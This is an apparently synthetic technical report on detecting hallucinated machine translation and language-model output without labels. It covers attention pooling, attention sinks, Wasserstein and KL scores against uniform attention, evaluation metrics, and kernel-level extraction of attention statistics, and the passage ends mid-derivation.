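# Detecting hallucinated outputs from anomalous attention without labelled data

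## Hallucination, attention and anomaly detection

A hallucination is output that a model's input does not support or, where there is no input text to check against, output that is factually wrong. Hallucinations are often fluent, so a reader who cannot check the source has little reason to doubt them. One way to detect them automatically is to examine attention, the mechanism most current text generators use to give a numerical weight to each piece of text they draw on at each step. A model may distribute these weights unusually when its input does not support its output. A detector can therefore measure how far the weights are from a reference for normal behaviour and flag output beyond a certain distance, without needing labelled examples of hallucinations.

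Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues developed this method for machine translation in *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (2022). Researchers have since tried it on other translation models, on summarisation and, in modified forms, on large language models, with results ranging from useful to no better than chance.

### How a translation model produces text

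The models in that first study have two parts: an encoder, which processes the source sentence, and a decoder, which generates the translation. Both work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example of translating "The green witch arrived" into Spanish as "Llegó la bruja verde". The encoder turns the source tokens into a list of vectors, one per token. From these vectors and the translation so far, the decoder computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It outputs "llegó", adds that to the translation, computes again, outputs "la", and continues until it produces a token that marks the end of the sentence. In practice, most systems keep several candidate translations going at once and choose among them at the end. A decoder can often continue a sentence plausibly from its own earlier words alone,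 which is one reason a hallucination can read so well.

Cross-attention connects the decoder to the source. The standard form comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, who introduced the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all the models discussed here. At step *i* the decoder computes a query vector *q*. Each source token *j* has a key vector *k* and a value vector *v*, both computed from the encoder's output. The weight of source token *j* at step *i* is

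$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d})}$$

where *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. The exponential makes every weight positive and the division makes the weights at each step sum to 1. The decoder then receives the average of the value vectors under these weights.

An attention map is the matrix of all these weights, with a row for each generated token and a column for each source token. For the green witch it might look like this (the numbers are invented):

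| | The | green | witch | arrived | end of sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| llegó | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| la | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| bruja | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| verde | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A real model produces many such maps for one sentence. The German-English model that Guerreiro and colleagues studied has six decoder layers, each with eight attention heads. A head is one copy of the attention mechanism with its own learned parameters. The model therefore produces 48 cross-attention maps per translation, but the detector uses only the average of the eight in the last layer.

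Every row of these maps always sums to 1, so a decoder that makes no use of the source cannot show it by attending to the source less. Any sign of trouble must lie in where the weight goes, such as onto a full stop or the end-of-sentence token. A weight also measures how much of a source token enters the average, not how much that average influences the next word. Each layer adds the average to what the decoder had already computed, which can outweigh it. In *HalOmi*, a benchmark of annotated translations in 18 directions, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) warn against mistaking attention for attribution, the measurement of what actually contributed to an output.

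### Self-attention and decoder-only models

A decoder layer also contains self-attention, in which the tokens of one sequence attend to each other. *Introduction to Transformers* (2023) places self-attention before cross-attention in the layer. Both use the same formula, but in self-attention the queries, keys and values all come from the same sequence. A mask also stops each token from attending to later ones by setting their scores to minus infinity before the exponential, which makes their weights zero.

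Most large language models have no separate encoder and use only self-attention. *Taming the Beast* (2021), on conversational models, depicts this arrangement, with input followed by output in a single sequence under a single mask. Each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it, so the attention map is a square with an empty upper triangle. The number of tokens each one can attend to grows with its position, from one for the first token to a hundred for the hundredth.

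This changes what a detector can measure. The prompt and the answer so far now share a total attention weight of 1, so the prompt's share can shrink, which cannot happen in cross-attention. But it can also shrink without any hallucination, because a longer answer has more of its own tokens to attend to. There is also no ready-made matrix of output against source, so someone has to decide which columns count as the source. When a question is asked without a document, there may be none.

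### Unsupported content and false content

That last case brings in the second sense of the word. In translation, a hallucination is content that the source does not support, whether or not it is true. If a German sentence about a hotel's windows is translated as praise for its staff, the translation is a hallucination even if the praise is accurate, while a faithful translation of a false sentence is not a hallucination. When someone asks a language model a bare factual question, there is no source, and "hallucination" usually means an answer that is wrong about the world. The argument from attention fits the first sense much more naturally, since attention to a source can at least in principle show when the output is detached from it. This report uses the first sense whenever it discusses translation.

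Not every bad translation is a hallucination. Dale and colleagues had their annotators count a wrong word as hallucinated only if no source word belonged to the same broad category of meaning or had a semantic connection to it, and no reasonable theory could explain how a source word led to it. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022) likewise excludes from hallucinations wrong names and dates, which are failed attempts to translate something in the source, and translations that merely leave part of the source out.

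Their classification of what remains builds on Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, who separated detached hallucinations, fluent but wholly inadequate, from oscillatory ones, which repeat phrases. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins found that many fluent hallucinations keep some link to the source, and so divided the detached kind by severity. The appendix to the 2022 detector paper has a real example of each type:

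| Type | German source | Meaning of the source | Model's English output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully detached | "Die Zimmer beziehen, die Fenster mit Aussicht öffnen, tief durchatmen, staunen." | Move into the rooms, open the windows onto the view, breathe deeply, marvel | "The staff were very friendly and helpful." |
| Strongly detached | "Fraktion der Grünen / Freie Europäische Allianz" | The Greens/European Free Alliance group in the European Parliament | "Independence and Democracy Group", with a note on its UKIP and Irish members |
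| Oscillatory | A sentence on the Pearl Index, named after the statistician who introduced the formula | The usual measure is the Pearl Index | "The term "Pearl Index" refers to the term "Pearl Index" (or "Pearl Index")", and on in the same loop |

The strongly detached example shows why that type is awkward. The output is about the wrong party, but it still reflects some of the source because it describes a political group in the European Parliament.

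### Why treat hallucinations as anomalies

Training a classifier to tell hallucinations from good translations requires many examples of both, but hallucinations are rare. Earlier studies of models on familiar kinds of text had reported rates between 0.2% and 2%, and Guerreiro, Voita and Martins expected a rate near the bottom of that range in their own cleaner setting. They therefore took about 1.3 million translations, picked 3,415 that at least one existing detector had marked as suspicious, and had professional translators annotate them. The translators found 294 hallucinations (118 fully detached, 90 strongly detached and 86 oscillatory), 1,073 translations with lesser errors and 2,048 correct translations. At a rate of 0.2%, they would have had to annotate about 147,000 randomly sampled translations to find as many hallucinations.

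Researchers have often made artificial hallucinations instead. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) reports that much earlier work trained classifiers on synthetic data or studied models under deliberately disturbed inputs. A detector developed this way may learn to recognise the disturbance, and Dale and colleagues caution that conclusions from such data may not apply to natural hallucinations.

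Anomaly detection gets around the shortage of examples by modelling only normal outputs, which any decent translation system produces in abundance. A scoring function *s* gives each output a number that grows with its distance from normal, and the detector flags the output if *s* exceeds a threshold τ. Banks use the same scheme to detect card fraud, where a purchase can look suspicious without resembling any known fraud. Similarly, such a detector might catch a type of hallucination that nobody has described yet.

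Anomaly detection without labelled hallucinations uses "unusual" as a proxy for "wrong". This works only if hallucinations are unusual in whatever the score measures, and if good outputs are similar enough for the difference to show. It also leaves open who decides what is normal. Some judgement of quality may still be needed to keep bad translations out of the reference set.

### From odd attention maps to a hypothesis

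Researchers have suspected that attention can reveal hallucinations for about as long as they have used the term in neural machine translation. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018; usually cited in later papers as Lee et al.) applied the term to translations "completely untethered from the source material" and reported signatures of them in the attention matrix.

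A year later, Bérard, Calapodescu and Roux (2019) reported the same pattern in *Naver Labs Europe's Systems for the WMT19 Machine Translation Robustness Task*. Their French-English system for Reddit posts translated a remark about having found a champion as "I've never seen videos that SEXY !!!". In the attention maps of such outputs, almost all the weight sat on the source's end-of-sentence token. A training pair whose two halves did not match produced a similar map, so the researchers used attention to filter training data. They forced the model to reproduce the given translations in a large web corpus, computed the entropy of each attention map (how spread out the weights are) and the share of French words that received little attention, and discarded bad pairs using thresholds set by hand. With language and length filters already in place, the attention filter cut the hallucinations on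 their test set from ten to none, but translation quality on the standard BLEU measure fell from 39.6 to 38.7.

Raunak and colleagues studied hallucination through memorisation. They added a common word to the front of the hundred training sentences their model had most nearly memorised, and did the same to a random hundred. Of the memorised sentences, 51 produced a hallucination, against one of the random ones. Attention for the memorised set also had lower average entropy (1.85 against 2.70) and placed more weight on the last source token (0.35 against 0.25). This evidence is indirect, since the comparison is between sentences prone to hallucination and others, not between hallucinations and good translations. *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations* (2022) used a layer-by-layer analysis to link hallucinations to deficient encoders as well as vulnerable cross-attention,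 and found that cross-attention partly repaired the encoder's errors.

To detect hallucinations, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins ranked natural translations by the share of attention on the end-of-sentence token. Almost all the outputs this method flagged were correct, so good translations can also concentrate attention on that token. A second rule, the share of source words that receive a total attention weight below 0.2, did better.

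The 2022 detector paper, which shares two of its four authors with that study, abandons the search for any one pattern. Its central hypothesis is that hallucinations, because the source does not support them, may have cross-attention patterns statistically different from those of good translations. Since the hypothesis does not specify how the patterns differ, Guerreiro and colleagues could treat detection as an anomaly problem and use a distance between attention distributions as the score. The hypothesis is weaker than the earlier heuristics, but it still assumes that detachment from the source detectably affects the attention weights. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between models.

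### Measuring a detector

Testing the hypothesis requires labels, even though the detector doesn't use them. Two measures are common in the literature, and a toy example can define both. Suppose a detector scores ten outputs. Four are hallucinations, with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The other six score 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.1.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination scores higher than a randomly chosen other output. Four hallucinations and six other outputs make 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. The top two hallucinations each score higher than all six other outputs, the third scores higher than five and the fourth higher than four, so 21 pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 21/24, or 0.875. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random scoring averages 0.5. Some papers report AUROC as a percentage.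 Calculating AUROC doesn't require a threshold, so it measures how well a detector ranks outputs rather than how well it performs at any particular threshold.

FPR@90TPR, the false positive rate at a 90% true positive rate, does fix a threshold. It is the share of other outputs that the detector wrongly flags when the threshold is just low enough to catch 90% of the hallucinations, so lower is better. In the example, catching three of the four hallucinations would be only 75%, so the threshold has to drop below 0.4 to catch them all. The detector then also flags two of the six other outputs, those at 0.7 and 0.5, which gives an FPR@90TPR of 33%.

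A detector can have a respectable AUROC but a poor FPR@90TPR, because FPR@90TPR depends heavily on the hallucinations that are hardest to detect. If the last hallucination had scored 0.05 instead of 0.4, the AUROC would fall to 17/24, about 0.71, which still looks respectable. The FPR@90TPR would rise to 100%, because the detector would have to flag every output to catch that hallucination.

Neither figure reflects how rare hallucinations are. Among 100,000 translations with a hallucination rate of 0.2%, a detector with the toy example's 33% false positive rate would catch at least 180 of the 200 hallucinations but raise about 33,000 false alarms. A rate measured on the 3,415 annotated translations also does not carry over directly to everyday use, because some detector had already flagged each of them as suspicious.

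## Reducing attention maps to distributions that can be compared

An anomaly score has to compare one output with others, which is difficult with raw attention maps. For a single translation, they form a four-dimensional array with a weight $A_{l,h,i,j}$ for every decoder layer *l*, attention head *h*, output token *i* and source token *j*. In the German-English model from the 2022 detector study, a 20-token source with a 25-token translation yields 6 × 8 × 25 × 20 = 24,000 weights. Sentences of different lengths produce arrays of different sizes, which can't be subtracted entry by entry. The detector therefore reduces each array to a single distribution over the source tokens before computing any distance, and this discards information that no later score can recover.

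### The pooling recipe

Guerreiro and colleagues keep only the last decoder layer *L*, average its *H* heads, and then average over the *m* output tokens:

$$\Omega_{ij} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} A_{L,h,i,j} \qquad\qquad \pi_j = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Omega_{ij}$$

Each row of Ω is an average of rows that sum to 1, so it also sums to 1, and so does π. The vector π is the source attention distribution, and its entry $\pi_j$ is the share of attention that source token *j* receives over the whole translation.

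Guerreiro and colleagues use the last layer because earlier work had linked hallucinations to attention in that layer. Research on word alignment gives some independent reason to use late decoder layers. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, review attempts to infer word correspondences from attention weights and note that the results are noisy but tend to be better in the last layers. Finding out which layer detects hallucinations best would require separate experiments.

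Suppose a model translates "Damen und Herren" as "ladies and gentlemen", and that the average of its heads is this 3-by-4 map (the numbers are invented):

| | Damen | und | Herren | end of sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ladies | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| and | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| gentlemen | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| **Column sum** | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| **Divided by 3** | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

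The bottom row is the source attention distribution. Dividing by the number of output tokens makes translations of different lengths comparable. The older rule, which counts source words with a total weight below 0.2, uses the column sums without this division. Its threshold is therefore equivalent to an average of 0.067 per output token here, but only 0.005 in a 40-token translation.

### What the averages discard

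Using one layer out of six discards five-sixths of the maps. Averaging the heads then hides how they differ. If one head puts all its weight on the first source token and another puts all its weight on the second, their average is the same as if both had split their weight evenly between the two. Averaging also limits the effect of an anomaly in a single head. With eight heads, a complete change in one can move at most an eighth of the averaged weight.

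Averaging over output tokens loses both the order in which the model attended to the source tokens and the link between each output token and the source tokens it attended to. Shuffling the rows of the table above would leave the bottom row unchanged. Suppose a model translates a four-token source word for word, with practically all of each output token's attention on its counterpart. Every column then sums to about 1, so the source attention distribution is close to uniform, with about 0.25 on each token. A decoder that spread its attention evenly over the source at every step would produce nearly the same distribution. The entropy of the individual rows would separate the two cases, since it is close to zero in the first and at its maximum in the second.

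The average also dilutes local errors. If a model invents two tokens at the end of an otherwise sound 40-token translation, their rows get only 5% of the weight, however strange they are. The method therefore works better on translations that are detached from the source throughout than on those with one invented phrase. Keeping the full map would not solve everything, though. When the model copies the German source into its output, Guerreiro and colleagues find a mostly diagonal map, much like that of a word-for-word translation.

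### Attention sinks and end-of-sentence tokens

In the example, the largest share of attention goes to a token with no meaning of its own, as often happens in real models. A token that receives a lot of attention regardless of its meaning is called an attention sink. In translation models, it is usually the end-of-sentence token or the final punctuation mark.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà traced what this attention does in a German-English model trained on European Parliament proceedings. The end-of-sentence token had a value vector of almost zero length in every head, so attention to it adds almost nothing to the decoder's state, and the decoder relies mainly on the translation so far. For example, the model attended heavily to sentence-final tokens when it produced "gentlemen" after "ladies and", which takes little information from the source. Since the weights must sum to 1, attending to a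 sink lets the decoder reduce the source's influence. The choice of token is partly accidental, since the final punctuation mark took this role in one of five training runs with different random seeds.

Sinks can hold most of the attention weight. In NLLB-200, Meta's translation model for 200 languages, Dale and colleagues found about 75% of the weight on the end-of-sentence token in most heads. In *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, Mutisya and Mugane (2026) found that this token received 78–87% of the weight in translation from English into Swahili, Kikuyu, Somali and Luo, averaged over all layers and heads. Ordinary words and word fragments received 9–17%. If a sink holds 80% of the weight in two translations, their distributions overlap by 80% even when the remaining attention falls on entirely different words.

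The obvious remedy is to remove the sinks and rescale what is left. With a mask $k_j$ that is 1 for tokens to keep and 0 for tokens to drop, an attention vector *a* becomes

$$a^*_j = \frac{a_j k_j}{\sum_{l} a_l k_l}$$

Mutisya and Mugane dropped special tokens, language tags, and 32 punctuation marks. They measured how even the attention was by its cosine similarity to a uniform distribution, where 100% means perfectly even. Dropping these tokens raised the similarity from 36.7% to 70.7% when the model processed existing translations, and from 28.7% to 53.8% when it generated its own. A detector that compares new outputs with stored attention from existing translations may therefore pick up the change of mode along with any hallucination.

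The result also depends on whether rows are rescaled before or after averaging. In the example, averaging first, then dropping the end-of-sentence token and rescaling, gives (0.42, 0.25, 0.33) for "Damen", "und" and "Herren". Dropping the token and rescaling each row before averaging gives (0.33, 0.28, 0.39), so "Herren" now has more weight than "Damen". Mutisya and Mugane rescale first, at every output step, layer and head. This gives each output token equal influence, including those for which the decoder hardly used the source. If a row has 95% of its weight on the sink, rescaling multiplies the remaining 5% by 20.

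Removing the weight on sink tokens can make the remaining weights more informative. In *Mask-Align* (2020), a study of word alignment, ignoring attention to the final punctuation mark improved the alignment error rate of standard attention by 7.7 points. For detecting hallucinations, however, the weight on the sink may itself be evidence. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) reports a high correlation, in almost every layer, between attention to the end-of-sentence token and the contribution of the decoder's own state, which carries the part of the translation already generated. In a hallucination, one would expect the model to rely heavily on that state at the expense of the source.

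Removing the sink can hide a difference in how much the decoder uses the source. Suppose a second output for the same source has the source attention distribution (0.025, 0.015, 0.020, 0.940), compared with (0.25, 0.15, 0.20, 0.40) for the first. The decoder has almost stopped using the source in the second case, but removing the last entry and rescaling the rest makes the two distributions identical. Removal therefore makes sense where the sink's share is roughly constant, but is risky where that share varies with use of the source. A detector could also keep the share as a separate number. Dale and colleagues tested their scores both with and without the end-of-sentence token, and those results are best covered with their wider test of the method.

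The right mask depends on the model. In large language models, the usual sink is the first token. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) explains this sink as a way to avoid mixing information from different tokens too thoroughly. According to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), the first token's key and value vectors are unusually short, but its key still attracts high weights because it points in nearly the same direction as the queries. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) finds no attention sink in newer models that scale the output of each attention step with a learned gate. Applying a first-token mask to those models would remove ordinary attention.

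### What changes with self-attention

In a decoder-only model, each row of the map is longer than the one before, and the prompt and the response share its total. Take a prompt of two tokens, P1 and P2, and a response of three, R1 to R3:

| | P1 | P2 | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | – | – |
| R2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | – |
| R3 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
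| **Column sum** | 1.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The table leaves out the rows for the prompt tokens, which are the same whatever the response.

Dividing the column sums by three gives a valid distribution but puts late tokens at a disadvantage, because only one row can attend to R3, while all three can attend to P1. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) corrects for this by dividing each token's total by the remaining length of the sequence. In the example, dividing by the number of response rows that can attend to each token gives 0.53, 0.20, 0.13, 0.15 and 0.10. These averages reduce the disadvantage, but they add up to 1.12, so a detector has to rescale them into a probability distribution before it applies a distance defined for distributions.

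Another option is to keep only the prompt columns and rescale them, giving (0.73, 0.27). This is the closest equivalent of the source attention distribution, but it discards how much attention the prompt received in the first place. That share falls from 0.90 to 0.70 to 0.60 over the three rows. Some of the fall is just the growing response. The lookback ratio, from an earlier detector called Lookback Lens, corrects for this by comparing the average weight per prompt token with the average weight per response token:

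$$\text{ratio}_i = \frac{\text{prompt share}/P}{\text{prompt share}/P + \text{response share}/t}$$

where *P* is the number of prompt tokens and *t* the number of response tokens visible at that step. In the example the ratio goes from 0.82 to 0.70 to 0.69, so the last step, where the raw share dropped by another tenth, shows almost no change. Entropy needs a similar correction, since a row with more tokens can spread its weight more widely. Dividing it by the logarithm of the number of visible tokens puts every row on a scale from 0 to 1.

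Attention sinks also make the prompt's share of attention harder to interpret. In Llama 3.2 3B, Binkowski and colleagues found that the strongest sink in a head almost always lies in the prompt and is typically the beginning-of-sequence token. The lower a sink ranked, the more likely it was to lie in the response, particularly on mathematical word problems. A high share for the prompt may therefore reflect attention to one placeholder token and be weak evidence of whether the model used the document it received.

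### Getting the weights out of a fast attention kernel

Extracting attention maps is easy for single-sentence translation because the maps are small. Scoring them is also fast. Guerreiro and colleagues scored all 3,415 annotated translations without a graphics processor, taking under half a second for distance from uniform attention and a little over four minutes for distance from stored distributions. Long documents require much more memory because the size of a self-attention map grows with the square of the sequence length. At two bytes per weight, the maps for a layer with 32 heads need about 1 GiB at 4,096 tokens and 64 GiB at 32,768.

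Models avoid this with kernels (small programs for the graphics processor) that never hold the complete map at once. FlashAttention, a widely used one, processes the keys in blocks. For each row *i*, it keeps the largest score so far, a running total of exponentials and a running sum of value vectors, and it rescales both totals whenever it finds a larger score. This gives the exact attention output and one normalising constant for the row, $\text{LSE}_i$, which is the logarithm of the sum of the row's exponentiated scores. The attention weight between row *i* and token *j* is then $p_{ij} = \exp(s_{ij} - \text{LSE}_i)$, where $s_{ij}$ is the score between them.

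Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention with Statistics*, worked out how to obtain the quantities that detectors need without reconstructing the map. They sort them into four computation paths by the extra work involved:

| Path | Procedure | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Fused | Update running totals during the normal pass | Row entropy, largest weight in a row, prompt's share |
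| Lookup | Recompute a few weights per row, at positions known in advance | Weight on a fixed sink, on the previous token or on the token itself |
| Rescore | Recompute every score in a second pass | Column sums, and so the source attention distribution |
| Dense | Store the whole map | Scores that treat the map as a graph, or anything else that needs all the weights together |

Row entropy takes the fused path because of a convenient identity. Since $\log p_{ij} = s_{ij} - \text{LSE}_i$,

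$$H_i = -\sum_j p_{ij}\log p_{ij} = \text{LSE}_i - \sum_j p_{ij}s_{ij}$$

The kernel already computes the first term, so getting the entropy takes only one more running total per row. In the first row of the self-attention example, scores of log 6, log 3 and log 1 would produce the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The normalising constant is then log 10, or 2.303, and the weighted average score is 1.405. The entropy is the difference, 0.898, which matches the usual formula. *Sparse Attention for Video Generation Acceleration via Growing Sparsity and Reduced Search* (2026) derives the same identity to track entropy in a video model.

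The kernel cannot compute column sums in that pass. Until it finishes a row, it can compute each weight only up to a factor that depends on tokens it has yet to process. This factor differs between rows, so the kernel cannot add weights from different rows until those rows are complete. A second kernel has to recompute every score, convert it to a weight with the row's stored constant, and add the weight to its column's sum. This takes about half the multiplications of ordinary attention because the second kernel doesn't average value vectors.

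The detector from translation therefore needs one of the more expensive paths, but not the most expensive. If $c_{h,j}$ is the sum of column *j* in head *h*, the source attention distribution is

$$\pi_j = \frac{1}{Hm}\sum_{h=1}^{H} c_{h,j}$$

and any distance from it, whether to uniform attention or to stored examples, requires no further access to the model. The older rule based on total weights below 0.2 needs column sums too. The end-of-sentence token's share alone needs only a lookup. Dropping sinks after averaging adds nothing to the second pass, whereas rescaling each row first also requires that row's total weight on the tokens to keep, which the first pass can accumulate.

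Volodichev and colleagues measured how long it takes to extract all the statistics used by five published detectors, including column sums, from every head and layer of Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 36 layers. On an H100 graphics processor, extraction added 16% to the time of a forward pass at 2,000 tokens and 1.4% at 35,000. For the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, it added about 170% and 6%. The percentages fall partly because extraction has a fixed overhead of roughly 50 to 60 milliseconds per pass, which is a smaller share of a longer pass.

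These percentages also depend on response length, because the kernels compute statistics only for response rows. In tests of a single attention layer at 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, the full set of statistics, including column sums, added 16–19% when the response made up a tenth of the sequence and 53–58% when it made up half. A long answer to a short question would add relatively more overhead than a short answer about a long document.

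The memory saving is larger. Storing every layer's maps for an 8,400-token input would take 152 GiB, more than the processor holds. The per-token statistics take 22.5 KiB for each response token, or about 11 MiB for a 500-token answer. For a 7,200-token input with a 785-token response, even a dense method that processes one layer at a time and frees the memory after each needed an extra 2.1 GiB and 501 milliseconds, compared with 23 MiB and 53 milliseconds for the new kernels. The new kernels' results are also more precise, because the standard method rounds each weight to a low-precision format before summing.

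The implementation processes complete responses, using either the model that generated them or, for closed models, a second model that takes the responses as input. It does not yet work token by token during generation, and it doesn't support sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to a fixed number of recent ones.

Hybrid language models replace many of their attention layers with linear attention, which compresses earlier tokens into a fixed-size memory and has no softmax weights to pool, so no kernel can recover a map from these layers. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes such models by the ratio of all attention layers to full-attention layers. At a ratio of 6 to 1, a 24-layer model has four layers with a map, and the last layer may not be one of them. The remaining maps are informative, since *Who Asks, Who Answers*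 (2026) finds that the softmax layers perform the retrieval in hybrid models. But the linear layers help build the query that determines what the softmax layers retrieve, and that part of the process produces no attention map.

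## Scoring by distance from uniform attention

Once attention is reduced to one distribution over the source tokens, a detector needs a reference distribution and a way to measure distance from it. The simplest reference is uniform attention, which gives each of *n* source tokens a share of 1/*n*. It requires no stored examples, and the rough argument for it is that a translation that covers the whole source should draw on all of it. *Resurrecting Submodularity for Neural Text Generation* (2019) similarly treats a more even spread of total attention as a sign that a translation covers more of the source. Guerreiro and colleagues score outputs by the Wasserstein distance between their attention and uniform attention, and call this Wass-to-Unif.

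### The Wasserstein distance and its cost function

Picture a distribution as piles of earth, one for each source token. The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one set of piles into another. A transport plan γ lists how much mass to move from each token *i* to each token *j*, and a cost function *c* sets the price of moving one unit. For two distributions μ and ν,

$$W(\mu,\nu) = \min_{\gamma \geq 0} \sum_{i,j} \gamma_{ij}\, c(i,j) \qquad \text{with} \qquad \sum_j \gamma_{ij} = \mu_i, \quad \sum_i \gamma_{ij} = \nu_j$$

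The two conditions ensure that the plan starts from μ and ends at ν. Mass that stays where it is costs nothing.

Suppose first that every move costs 1, however far the mass travels. The cheapest plan then leaves in place whatever the two distributions have in common and moves the rest, so

$$W(\mu,\nu) = 1 - \sum_j \min(\mu_j, \nu_j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j |\mu_j - \nu_j|$$

This is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1. The factor of one half corrects for counting each unit of mass moved twice, as a shortfall at one token and a surplus at another. For example, moving all the mass from one token to another gives absolute differences that add up to 2, but a distance of 1. A remark in *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018), a standard text, omits the half. Omitting it would double every score but wouldn't change any ranking.

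Alternatively, the cost can be the number of positions the mass travels, $c(i,j) = |i-j|$. Consider the boundary between tokens *k* and *k* + 1, and let $F(k)$ be the total mass on the first *k* tokens. If μ has more mass than ν to the left of the boundary, the excess has to cross it, and each unit pays 1 to do so. Adding up the boundaries gives

$$W_1(\mu,\nu) = \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} |F_\mu(k) - F_\nu(k)|$$

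This is the area between the two cumulative distributions. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) gives the general form of the result. With either cost function, the distance reduces to a short sum, so computing it doesn't require a solver.

### Wass-to-Unif and its relatives

Wass-to-Unif uses the equal cost:

$$s(\pi) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \left|\pi_j - \tfrac{1}{n}\right|$$

The total excess over the uniform share of attention must equal the total shortfall, so the score is that excess. Guerreiro and colleagues chose this cost function to detect attention concentrated on a few tokens, wherever those tokens are in the sentence.

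Some detectors use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence instead. It averages the logarithm of the ratio between two distributions, and with a uniform reference it simplifies to

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, u) = \sum_j \pi_j \log\frac{\pi_j}{1/n} = \log n + \sum_j \pi_j \log \pi_j = \log n - H(\pi)$$

where *H* is the entropy. For a fixed number of tokens, ranking outputs by KL divergence from uniform is therefore the same as ranking them by entropy in reverse.

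Suppose a five-token source has the source attention distribution (0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05). Only the first token exceeds the uniform share of 0.20, and its surplus is 0.50. The plan moves 0.10 to each of the next two tokens and 0.15 to each of the last two. At equal cost that comes to 0.50. By position it comes to 0.10 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.15 × 3 + 0.15 × 4 = 1.35. The entropy is 1.01 and log 5 is 1.61, so the KL divergence is about 0.60. Moving the peak to the middle changes only one of the three:

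| Source attention distribution | Total variation | KL divergence | Positional distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.35 |
| (0.10, 0.05, 0.70, 0.05, 0.10) | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

In a long source, putting all the attention on the last token gives nearly twice the positional distance from uniform as putting it all on the middle token, because mass in the middle has less far to move. A positional score would therefore give extra weight to attention on the end-of-sentence token, which also occurs in many good translations.

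Total variation and KL divergence don't always agree either. The distributions (0.60, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10) and (0.40, 0.40, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05) both have a total variation distance of 0.40, because the attention above the uniform share of 0.20 adds up to 0.40 in each. Their KL divergences are 0.38 and 0.35, since KL divergence also depends on how that surplus is divided.

### The effect of source length

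The highest possible Wass-to-Unif score depends on the length of the source. If *k* of the *n* source tokens receive more than the uniform share of 1/*n*, their combined attention is at most 1, so their combined surplus is at most 1 − *k*/*n*. The maximum score is therefore 1 − 1/*n*, reached when one token receives all the attention. This maximum is 0.80 for five tokens, 0.90 for ten and 0.98 for fifty. A detector that flags scores above 0.90 can never flag a translation of a source with ten tokens or fewer, even if the decoder attends only to the full stop.

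The score also rises with source length. If a decoder divides its attention evenly among only *k* of the *n* source tokens, the score is 1 − *k*/*n*. With four tokens in use, that gives 0.50 for an eight-token source and 0.90 for a forty-token one. A fixed threshold is therefore too lenient on short sources and too strict on long ones. Dividing by 1 − 1/*n* would give every length the same maximum, but here it would only change the scores to 0.57 and 0.92. Guerreiro and colleagues use the raw distance. KL divergence and positional distance also depend on length unless corrected, since their maximums are log *n* and (*n* − 1)/2.

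Attention sinks raise the minimum score, which narrows the range. A token whose share of the attention, *a*, exceeds 1/*n* adds *a* − 1/*n* to the score. If the end-of-sentence token receives 75% of the attention, as it does in most heads of NLLB-200, every translation of a twenty-token source scores between 0.70 and 0.95, regardless of quality.

### Why the order of averaging matters

Wass-to-Unif averages the attention over all output tokens and then measures one distance. A detector could instead measure the distance at each step and average the results. The table compares the two for three imaginary decoders, each translating a five-token source into five tokens:

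| Decoder's behaviour | Distance at each step, averaged | Distance after pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Attends to a different source token at each step | 0.80 | 0 |
| Attends to the same source token at every step | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Spreads its attention evenly at every step | 0 | 0 |

The first decoder is an ideal translator that works word by word, while the second stays on one token and ignores four-fifths of its source. Averaging the distances makes these two look alike. Pooling the attention first separates them, but it confuses the word-by-word translator with the third decoder.

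Pooling can lower a distance from uniform but never raise it. For KL divergence, the size of the drop has a simple form. If $\Omega_i$ is the attention at step *i* and *m* is the number of output tokens, the log *n* terms cancel and leave

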